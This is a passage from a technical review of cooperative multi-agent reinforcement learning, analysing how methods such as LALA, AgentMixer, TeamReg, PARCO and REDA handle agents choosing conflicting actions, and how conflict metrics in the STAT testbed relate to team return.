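| Discriminator sees one situation at a time | 0.888 | 0.402 | 0.449 | 0.712 |
| Agents copy the advice directly | 0.913 | 0.392 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| No advice | 0.874 | 0.414 | 0.015 | 0.990 |

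With seven agents, the methods perform similarly. With ten, LALA succeeds in about three quarters of the tests, while agents without advice almost always fail.

The entire difference in navigation time comes from how often the teams fail, and LALA doesn't make successful teams faster. Since a failed episode counts as a navigation time of 1, we can work out the average time of the successful ones. This is about 10 steps for all five methods with seven agents, and 10.8 steps for LALA and both of its variants with ten agents.

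Jin and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the advisor. It gave worse advice with one or three layers than with two. They suggest that three layers may do worse because the features of different nodes become more similar as layers are added, which makes it harder to give agents different advice.

### Failed runs and a simpler rule

Averages over three runs can hide a run that failed completely. However, LALA's average of 0.757 with ten agents means that its worst run succeeded at least 27% of the time, even if the other two were perfect. No run without advice can have exceeded 4.5%, so LALA did better than no advice in every run. The comparison with LALA's own variants is less certain. An average of 0.520 could come from one failed run and two runs at 0.78, in which case a single unlucky seed would explain the whole difference.

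Earlier results suggest that training on this task can collapse abruptly. *Information-Bottleneck-Based Behavior Representation Learning for Multi-agent Reinforcement learning* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method without advice and reported that its success rate fell gradually from 99.3% with three agents to 87.8% with seven. The success rate of a related method fell from 91.2% with six agents to 0.0% with seven. One more agent should not make the task impossible, so training probably failed. Training may also have failed for the ten agents without advice, and LALA's main benefit may be that it makes such failures less likely. Results for eight and nine agents would help to show this, but the LALA paper gives success rates only for seven and ten.

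A much simpler method would always succeed: the designer numbers the agents and sends agent 1 to target 1, agent 2 to target 2 and so on. The diagonal of the 15-metre square is 21.2 metres, so every agent arrives within 22 steps. If all positions are uniformly random, the last of ten agents arrives after about 14 steps on average, or 0.47 of the maximum time. This is less than LALA's 0.516, which includes its failures. With seven agents, the fixed rule takes about 0.45 of the maximum time, so LALA is faster but fails 7% of the time.

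The agents could do better still with an assignment solver, an algorithm that finds the best way to match agents to targets. Each agent observes all the positions, so each could run the same solver and take its own target from the result without exchanging messages. Jin and colleagues did not compare LALA with either of these methods or with auto-regressive policies. Their experiment shows that advice improves one learning method, but it does not show that the task needs a learned advisor.

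LALA's agents also share one network, so they rely on their different positions to make different choices. Two agents at the same point with the same recent history would keep choosing the same target, and after training the advisor is no longer there to separate them.

No independent test of LALA seems to have followed. *Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a short conference version, reports the same success rates. Action conflicts have also appeared with other methods. *Fact-based Agent modeling for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows selected episodes of a similar navigation task in which agents trained with the common methods IPPO and MAPPO compete for the same landmark. Agents trained with the paper's own method, which learns a representation of the teammates, switch to another landmark.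 The selected episodes don't show how often conflicts occur under each method.

### Why agents can fail to copy a coordinated teacher

In LALA's experiment, direct copying worked with seven agents and failed completely with ten. The paper doesn't establish why, but a known weakness of copying a central teacher is that separate agents can't reproduce the link between their choices if the teacher alternates between several good plans.

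*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* gives an example in which three agents each name a number and succeed if the sum is 10. The teacher has agent 1 choose 3 or 4 at random, agent 2 say 3, and agent 3 say whatever number brings the sum to 10. The teacher always succeeds, but separate agents that copy it succeed only half the time because agent 3 no longer sees what agent 1 chose. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) describes the same failure for two agents that must choose opposite actions, and proposes a random signal that the agents share during execution, much like the shared draw in SYNC.

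In the XOR game, suppose the teacher plays (1, 2) with probability $q$ and (2, 1) otherwise. If each agent copies its own part of this policy and samples its action independently, the agents succeed with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 50% for $q = 0.5$ and 82% for $q = 0.9$. With two agents, greedy execution solves the problem unless $q$ is exactly one half, because each agent takes its part of the more common plan.

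With three agents, even greedy execution can fail. For example, suppose a teacher for the permutation game uses all six solutions. It assigns probability 0.2 to each of the four solutions in which agent 1 or agent 2 takes action 1, and 0.1 to each of the other two. The table shows how often each agent takes each action.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
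| Agent 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Agent 3 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The teacher never causes a collision. But if the agents copy these frequencies and then act greedily, agents 1 and 2 both take action 1 every time, and the team gets no reward.

A teacher can also rely on information that the agents lack. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two agents that must cross through one of two passages. Each passage has room for two small agents or one big one, and the agents' sizes change between episodes. A teacher that sees both sizes sends two small agents through the shorter passage together. Each agent sees only its own size, so agents that copy the teacher sometimes jam the passage. They should instead always use different passages, but the teacher has no reason to show them this plan.

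### AgentMixer

As a remedy, Li and colleagues train the central policy and the separate policies together and restrict how far they can differ. A network called the policy modifier takes the full state and all agents' policies and combines them into a joint policy, which the team uses during training. Under this restriction, the most probable joint action must consist of the most probable action under each agent's own policy. This rules out the teacher in the last table. The modifier can still coordinate how the agents explore around these actions.

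For continuous actions, such as motor forces, each agent's policy sets the average action and the modifier sets only the spread. For discrete actions, the modifier adds a learned shift to the logarithm of each probability. In the XOR game, an agent with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 needs a shift of only about 0.2 to favour the other action. The modifier could therefore switch both agents at once and let the team try (1, 2) and (2, 1) without passing through (1, 1). However, the formula for discrete actions doesn't fully enforce the restriction, because the most probable joint action can differ from the agents' own preferences if the learned shifts always favour the same action.

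The paper also proves that the separate policies form an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which the team can gain at most $\epsilon$ by changing how it modifies the agents' actions. Because the proof defines $\epsilon$ as the gap between the reward reached in training and the best possible reward, the result holds however badly training goes. For example, two agents that toss fair coins in the XOR game satisfy it with $\epsilon = 0.5$.

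In one experiment, each leg of a simulated ant was a separate agent that observed only itself. AgentMixer clearly outperformed the other methods, including the Multi-Agent Transformer, which uses a central policy even during execution. Agents that simply imitated a central teacher did badly on their own, although the teacher had performed well in training.

On SMACv2, a more random version of the StarCraft challenge, AgentMixer won 66% to 71% of battles with five units per side, compared with 51% to 63% for the best other method on each map. With ten per side, it came first on one map, tied on another and came second on the third. But Li and colleagues found that agents with access to the full state did about as well as agents without it. Missing information therefore isn't the main difficulty in this benchmark, and we can learn little from these results about the problem of the two passages.

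Li and colleagues also report that only AgentMixer and the Multi-Agent Transformer found the best joint action in the climbing game, a matrix game with a maximum reward of 11. The game's payoff table has only one optimal joint action, although they describe two, and the next best earns 7. The game therefore tests whether agents can avoid settling for second best, not whether they can choose between equally good joint actions.

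The modifier makes training slower. With five units per side, AgentMixer took 68% longer than MAPPO, and with ten it took two and a half times as long.

### Other ways to keep the teacher within reach

In Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization, a teacher collects experience by choosing actions for one agent at a time. In each round, the method improves the teacher, trains the separate agents to match it, and then resets it to the agents' joint policy so that it stays close to what they can do. On 43 tasks, the method consistently outperformed strong methods with decentralised execution and matched or beat fully centralised ones. In theory, no round lowers the expected reward, but the team can still get stuck at a suboptimal joint policy, as it can with sequential updates.

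*Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts the central policy and the separate agents to each other. Both collect training data, and the agents' share grows over time. When the method estimates the value of later steps, it assumes half the time that the agents will choose the actions themselves. The central policy thus learns to value situations that the agents can handle without it.

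In *CADP*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues let the agents exchange information during most of training and then remove the connections. Agent $i$ gives a weight to each teammate and a weight $c_{i,i}$ to itself, and these weights add up to 1. An added loss of $-\ln c_{i,i}$ for each agent trains it to rely on itself. With ten equally weighted agents, this loss is 2.3 per agent, and it falls to zero when the agent relies only on itself. On the hardest of three StarCraft maps, the method raised QMIX's win rate from 24% to 93% and MAPPO's from 35% to 90%. The agents did almost as well after losing the connections as before. Removing the connections can work only if the agents don't need their teammates' private information. They do need it in Top-K selection, where the two agents with the highest private numbers must act, so the task would no longer be solvable without the connections.

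### Predictable teammates and a coach

*Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) tests two methods that add coordination losses during training, after which the agents act separately. Both build on MADDPG, in which separate policies learn from central value estimates.

In the first method, TeamReg, each agent learns to predict its teammates' actions from its own observation, and the teammates learn to act as the agent predicts. If an agent can tell that a teammate is heading for landmark A, it can choose a different landmark.

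The second method, CoachReg, adds a coach that sees all observations and selects one of four modes for the whole team. Each mode switches on a different quarter of the units in the first hidden layer of every agent's network. Agents in the same mode can still take different actions because each has its own network, much as players in a football play have different parts. The agents learn to select the same mode from their own observations, so that they still switch together when the coach is gone. SYNC's agents instead use shared random numbers to pick a common plan.

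The researchers tried 50 random settings for each method on each task, then trained the best one ten more times. The table gives the average return and its standard error for the three fully cooperative tasks. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks. In Bounce, two agents joined by a spring must deflect a ball towards a target. In Chase, two agents must trap a faster prey.

| Method | Spread | Bounce | Chase |
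| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MADDPG | 159 ± 6 | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 834 ± 80 |
| MADDPG with one shared network | 47 ± 8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 980 ± 64 |
| Prediction of teammates only | 183 ± 10 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 946 ± 69 |
| Modes without a coach | 221 ± 11 | 3.7 ± 1.1 | 722 ± 82 |
| TeamReg | 216 ± 12 | 5.8 ± 1.3 | 917 ± 90 |
| CoachReg | 210 ± 12 | 7.4 ± 1.2 | 949 ± 54 |

Both methods improved on MADDPG by about a third in Spread, the task that most clearly requires agents to make different choices. The modes worked just as well there without the coach, so the coach doesn't explain that gain, although it probably explains the one in Bounce. Prediction alone improved the return less than half as much as TeamReg did, which suggests that making agents predictable also helps.

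The shared network did worst in Spread and best in Chase. Roy and colleagues note that the best strategy in Chase is for both agents to move symmetrically. The gap in Spread is much larger than any effect of the coach or of TeamReg.

CoachReg was also the only method that reliably learned to score in a football scenario with three attackers, although its average return was only 0.088, compared with 0.004 for MADDPG. In a fourth task, where two linked agents had separate goals and rewards, TeamReg lowered the average return from 18.1 to 8.8. One agent often learned to drag the other to its own goal, a danger that doesn't arise when all agents share one reward.

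When the researchers increased the number of agents and landmarks in Spread from three to six, no method solved the task. LALA handled ten agents, but on a different task, so this result doesn't show that these methods are worse. LALA's agents pick a target from a list and move towards it automatically, while agents in Spread have to learn to steer and earn a reward only when they are on a landmark.

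## Penalties, arbitration and the measurement of conflicts

Advisors and coaches change how agents learn. Designers can also leave the agents' policies independent and change the rules around them. They can subtract reward for each conflict, use a rule to decide which agent keeps a contested action, or have the agents submit values to a solver that assigns the actions. With a penalty, agents still act entirely on their own after training. The other two methods need a mechanism to compare the agents' choices or values before anyone acts.

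### Subtracting reward for each conflict

In the XOR game, suppose the team loses $c$ whenever both agents choose the same action. If $J$ is the probability that they choose differently, the expected reward becomes

$$J - c(1-J) = (1+c)J - c.$$

A conflict penalty of $c$ scales and shifts the reward but doesn't change the best policies. Two agents with a shared policy still succeed at most half the time, and identical agents still can't separate under exact gradients. The penalty only strengthens the learning signal. For example, an entropy bonus now needs a weight above $(1+c)/2$, rather than $1/2$, to keep the agents at one half.

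When the reward is all-or-nothing, a penalty for conflicts helps more in a larger team. Suppose the team loses $\lambda$ for every agent beyond the first that chooses the same action. If $n$ agents choose $D$ different actions, the penalty is $\lambda(n-D)$. It shrinks by $\lambda$ with each additional different action the agents choose, so they can learn from partial progress.

If agents can wait, however, a large penalty can stop them from working. Suppose two robots choose between two targets, each worth $v$ to the team, and robot 1 picks one at random. If robot 2 also goes to a target, half the time it adds $v$ and half the time it causes a conflict with penalty $c$, for an average gain of $(v-c)/2$. Once $c$ exceeds $v$, robot 2 does better by waiting. The large penalty in Jin and colleagues' navigation task can't have this effect, because their agents must always pick a target.

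Designers must also decide which agents to penalise for a conflict. 't Hoen and Bohte's agents learned faster when only some of the colliding agents were penalised, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary rewards for individual agents can change their incentives, encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions. For example, if only the more distant robot is penalised for a conflict, the closer one has no reason to yield, even when it could serve another target almost as easily.

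### Letting a rule decide who keeps the action

With arbitration, agents may choose the same action, but only one of them carries it out. The others take a harmless action instead, which is usually to do nothing.

*PARCO* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to plan routes for delivery vehicles. At each planning step, a network picks the next customer for every vehicle at once. The program then goes through the vehicles in order of priority, and any vehicle whose customer is already taken stays where it is. Suppose vehicles 1 and 2 pick customer 4, vehicle 3 picks customer 7, and their priorities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. Vehicle 2 keeps customer 4, vehicle 3 keeps customer 7, and vehicle 1 chooses again at the next step.

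The researchers compared four ways to set the priorities: at random, by lowest cost so far, by distance to the customer, and by the probability that the network assigned to the chosen action. Using the action probability worked best and also reduced conflict rates by 4%. A vehicle that stays put loses a step of computation but no driving time, because the routes are planned before any vehicle sets off. The choice of winner still matters because it determines which vehicle serves the customer.

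Planning is also faster when the method chooses for all vehicles at once rather than one after another. With 100 customers and seven vehicles, the method took about 0.1 seconds, and its longest route was on average 3% longer than that of a classical solver that ran for more than ten minutes. *GeoPAR* (2026), a more recent method for such problems, also removes duplicate assignments or replaces them with waiting.

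In *SCRIMP* (2023), a method for finding paths across a grid, agents check for collisions before they move and then draw at random which agent may go. The odds depend on learned estimates of the value to the team and on each agent's distance from its goal. An agent near its goal gets lower odds because another agent may need to get past that spot. Always letting the agent with the highest odds move worked slightly worse than drawing at random.

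Arbitration can also leave agents stuck. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025), a survey, notes that adding rule-based collision avoidance to learned policies may cause deadlocks, because the policies don't account for the forced moves. It therefore seems safer to train agents with the rule already in place. The losing agent also needs to observe a change, such as the contested task disappearing from its options. Otherwise, a greedy agent without memory will repeat its choice.

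### Assigning actions with a solver

A solver evaluates all agents and actions together instead of only the contested action. *Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Satellite Assignment Problems* (Holder, Jaques and Mesbahi, 2024) uses one to coordinate satellites and illustrates the method with a table of the estimated value of giving each task to each agent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
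| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

If each agent picks its best task, agents 1 and 2 both pick task 1, agent 3 picks task 3, and no agent does task 2. There are six ways to give each agent a different task.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | 10 + 0 + 5 = 15 |
| Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 2 | 10 + 1 + 4 = 15 |
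| Task 2 | Task 1 | Task 3 | 4 + 8 + 5 = 17 |
| Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 1 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 |
| Task 3 | Task 1 | Task 2 | 6 + 8 + 4 = 18 |
| Task 3 | Task 2 | Task 1 | 6 + 0 + 2 = 8 |

The best assignment is worth 18. Agent 2 gets task 1, although agent 1 values it more, because agent 2 has no good alternative.

Arbitration would do worse here. If agent 1 keeps task 1 because it has the higher value, agent 2 takes task 2 and the total is 15. If agent 2 keeps task 1, agent 1 takes task 2 and the total is 17. To reach 18, agent 3 has to give up task 3, although no other agent chose it.

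In general, let $\beta_{ij}$ be the value of giving task $j$ to agent $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if agent $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 otherwise. The solver computes

$$\alpha(\beta) = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}\,x_{ij},$$

where each agent gets exactly one task and each task goes to at most one agent. It therefore never assigns two agents to the same task, however poor the values are.

Checking every possible assignment quickly becomes impractical as the team grows. *Feasibility Ceilings Before Learning* (2026), a study of drone interception, notes that the Hungarian method finds the best assignment exactly, in time that grows with the cube of the team's size. Agents that learn everything from reward have to learn how to make this assignment too.

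The solver also breaks symmetry. If two agents in the XOR game value both actions equally, the two good assignments tie, and the solver picks one for the whole team. If each agent runs its own copy of the solver, the copies must list the agents in the same order and break ties the same way. An agent's row in the table then serves as its agent number.

### Learning the values for a satellite network

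The solver needs an estimate of each assignment's long-term value, because a satellite that takes a valuable task now may run out of power or be badly placed for the next one. In REDA, the method by Holder and colleagues, each agent learns the value $Q_i(o_i, j)$ of taking task $j$ when it observes $o_i$, including later rewards. The solver then assigns tasks based on these values.

After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards

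$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(o_i', x_i'),$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $o_i'$ is its next observation, and $x_i'$ is the task that the solver would assign to it next. Ordinary Q-learning would use the agent's highest-valued next task instead. Two agents could then both include the same future task in their estimates, although only one of them can get it.

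To explore, REDA adds random noise to the values before the solver runs. Early in training, it also sometimes assigns tasks by their immediate value alone. Both kinds of exploration go through the solver, so they don't cause conflicts either.

A small test shows why later rewards matter when assigning tasks. Three agents choose among three tasks for ten steps, and agent 1's choice determines what the tasks are worth at the next step. If each agent takes the task with its own number, the team earns 6 per step, or 60 in total. A different assignment earns 9 at the first step but only 3.2 at each later one, for a total of 37.8. REDA found the first plan, which is the best one, while IQL and IPPO, in which each agent learned from its own reward, settled on the second.

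Under COMA, which learns from the team reward, agents 1 and 3 chose the same task. In this test, agents that share a task split its value, so the team earned 5.5 per step. IQL and IPPO also failed, but their agents all chose different tasks, so only COMA's failure was an action conflict.

The main experiment simulated 324 satellites that provide internet access to 450 places on Earth. The number of possible assignments has almost 800 digits. Useful work drains a satellite's battery twice as fast as idling charges it, and a satellite that runs out of power receives no reward for the rest of the 100-step episode. Changing tasks also reduces the reward.

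REDA earned 20% to 50% more than the other methods. Under IQL and IPPO, many satellites duplicated each other's work. HAAL, a classical planner that avoids duplicate assignments, left satellites without power long before the end. REDA had no conflicts, but its solver guarantees this, so the result isn't evidence that the satellites learned to avoid them. The comparison with HAAL is better evidence about the learned values, because both methods use a solver.

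Coordinating the satellites requires communication at every step. Each satellite submits 11 values, one for each of its ten best tasks and one for all the others, so the solver needs 3,564 numbers in total. Holder (2024) notes in *Sequential Assignment Problems and Their Application to Task Allocation in Satellite Constellations* that central allocation requires a costly ground network and can cause long delays. Instead, every satellite could receive all the values and run the solver itself, or neighbouring satellites could exchange bids until each has a task.

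REDA also assumes that the team reward is the sum of separate rewards, one for each agent and its task. This assumption fails if, for example, the beams of two satellites interfere. The method does not cover tasks that need several agents, or agents that can do several tasks at once.

If the division of tasks can stay fixed, the agents need to communicate only once. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents share their value estimates at the start of an episode and use them to choose who does which task. This raised the team's success rate.

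### Counting conflicts in STAT

Conflicts are easy to count in the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), a simulation by Cardei and colleagues. When agents contest a task, the nearest one keeps it and the others idle for one step. All agents start at the same point on a grid, so at first they are equally near and the tie is broken by agent number. An agent that keeps a task is committed to it until it is done.

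Cardei and colleagues use three measures. At a given step, let $n(j)$ be the number of agents that choose task $j$. The conflict count is the number of contested tasks,

$$K = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[n(j) > 1],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Forced idling, $F$, is the number of agents that lose a contested task. Assignment diversity, $D$, is the number of different tasks that agents keep. Every agent that chooses either keeps its task or idles, so $D + F$ equals the number of agents choosing.

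The table applies these measures to five agents.

| Choices | Conflicts $K$ | Forced idling $F$ | Diversity $D$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A, A, B, B, C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A, A, A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A, A, A, A, A | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The second row has the most conflicts, but the last row is much worse for the team. Forced idling better indicates how much work the team loses.

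In the published results, the average diversity per agent is almost exactly the number of tasks completed per step divided by the number of agents, so it adds little information beyond the completion rate. With three agents and 12 tasks, for instance, one method completed 0.376 tasks per step, or 0.125 per agent, and its reported diversity was 0.126. This makes sense because an agent that keeps a task goes on to complete it.

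### Similar returns with different conflict rates

Cardei and colleagues trained up to nine methods in nine versions of STAT and compared every pair of methods within each version. In 121 of the 276 comparisons, the two methods' average returns were within 1% of each other. Of these, 31 pairs differed at least twofold in conflicts and 38 differed at least twofold in forced idling. Nine of the 121 pairs differed at least fivefold in one or both measures.

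The clearest example is the version with five agents and 100 tasks. IQL had a return of 6,106, and MAA2C, whose agents learn using a central value estimate, had 6,090. Despite the similar returns, IQL had six times as many conflicts per decision opportunity and nine times as much forced idling.

Some of these pairs repeat the same evidence. MAPPO and IPPO have identical average results in seven of the nine versions, so in those versions each comparison of another method with MAPPO appears again with IPPO. Their results probably match because every agent in STAT observes the full state, so MAPPO's central value estimate has no extra information. Some of the twofold differences may also be due to chance. In the smallest version, DQN had more than twice as many conflicts as IPPO, but with five runs each the difference wasn't statistically significant.

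DQN also had conflicts even though a single controller chose all the agents' actions. With three agents and 12 tasks, it averaged 0.12 conflicts per decision opportunity. Such a controller can avoid every conflict, but it may not learn to if conflicts hardly affect its reward.

### More agents or more tasks

The next table shows how conflicts varied with team size and the number of tasks on the largest grid. Each cell gives contested tasks, then forced idling, both per decision opportunity. FDQN is a central controller that avoids listing every joint action.

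| Method | 5 agents, 25 tasks | 9 agents, 25 tasks | 5 agents, 50 tasks | 5 agents, 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAA2C | 0.074 / 0.084 | 0.148 / 0.171 | 0.032 / 0.033 | 0.016 / 0.017 |
| FDQN | 0.089 / 0.099 | 0.209 / 0.270 | 0.054 / 0.059 | 0.025 / 0.027 |
| QMIX | 0.108 / 0.178 | 0.173 / 0.365 | 0.088 / 0.137 | 0.069 / 0.102 |
| IQL | 0.164 / 0.328 | 0.173 / 0.615 | 0.124 / 0.218 | 0.101 / 0.154 |

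Going from five to nine agents roughly doubled the conflicts under MAA2C and more than doubled them under FDQN. Under IQL, the number of contested tasks hardly changed, but forced idling almost doubled, which the conflict count alone does not show. Each contested task left an average of two agents idle with five agents and about three and a half with nine.

More tasks gave the agents more ways to avoid each other. When the number of tasks doubled, the conflict rate per decision opportunity fell by about half under MAA2C, as it would for agents choosing at random. It fell by only about a fifth to a quarter under IQL, probably because its agents kept favouring the same few tasks. The total number of conflicts generally rose, however, because the agents had more decisions to make.

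Adding agents didn't always raise the return. On a smaller grid with 12 tasks, going from three agents to five lowered the average return for six of the eight methods tested at both team sizes, although all eight completed tasks faster. This is partly because the team loses 1 per agent for nearly every step. Under MAPPO, three agents needed about 29 steps, or 88 agent-steps, while five needed about 22 steps, or 108 agent-steps.

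### Why a conflict penalty hardly changed the return

In the penalty test mentioned earlier, Cardei and colleagues checked whether the agents had conflicts simply because nothing in the reward discouraged them. They used five agents and 12 tasks, and deducted an extra 1 from the team's reward for each agent that lost a contested task. They left this penalty out when they measured the return.

| Method | Conflict rate with penalty | Change in conflict rate |
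| --- | --- | --- |
| FDQN | 0.076 | −22.4% |
| QMIX | 0.124 | −11.7% |
| IQL | 0.233 | −3.8% |

The task return still changed by less than 0.4%, because an agent loses 1 per step whether it is idling or travelling. Forced idling therefore lowers the return only if it delays the completion of a task. If the whole team finishes one step later, the five agents lose 5 in total, or about 1% of a return of 500, but they may lose nothing if a different agent finishes last anyway. The reward for a task also falls slightly every ten steps, but in this version a task completed just after one of these drops loses at most about 1.1.

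The penalty also prevented few conflicts in absolute terms. FDQN's conflict rate fell by about 0.022, and its episodes lasted about 22 steps. Whether the rate is per step, per decision opportunity or per task, the reduction is at most about half a conflict per episode. Even if each of these conflicts had delayed the whole team by a step, preventing them would have raised the return by only about 0.5%.

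A penalty of 1 is small compared with the reward for completing a task, which ranges from about 33 for the first task to 64 for the last. A larger penalty might prevent more conflicts, but the researchers tested only this one. The penalty discourages conflicts but doesn't specify which agent should yield. This is consistent with the differences between methods, since FDQN's controller chooses every agent's action and can decide which one yields, whereas each IQL agent must guess what the others will do.

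### Few conflicts can mean little work

Cardei and colleagues also tested MAPPO and IPPO in a simulated warehouse, where agents fetch shelves through shared aisles. They counted how often an agent tried to move forward but stayed where it was. The table shows the results for teams of four in episodes of 500 steps.

| Warehouse | Method | Blocked forward moves | Deliveries per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
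| Tiny | MAPPO | 2.1% | 4.7 |
| Tiny | IPPO | 2.9% | 18.5 |
| Small | MAPPO | 0.16% | 0.12 |
| Small | IPPO | 2.3% | 2.7 |

In the small warehouse, MAPPO's agents almost never got in each other's way, but they made only about one delivery every eight episodes. IPPO's agents were blocked 14 times as often per attempted move and delivered over 20 times as much. These results show that a low conflict rate can come from agents that hardly do the task, but they varied too widely between the five runs, especially in the tiny warehouse, to establish that IPPO is generally better there.

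Penalising blocked moves could even make the less productive team score higher. Suppose half of the 2,000 actions in a small-warehouse episode are attempts to move forward. IPPO's agents would then be blocked about 23 times and MAPPO's about twice. Each delivery earns a reward of 1, so a penalty of 0.13 per blocked move would be enough to give MAPPO the higher score.
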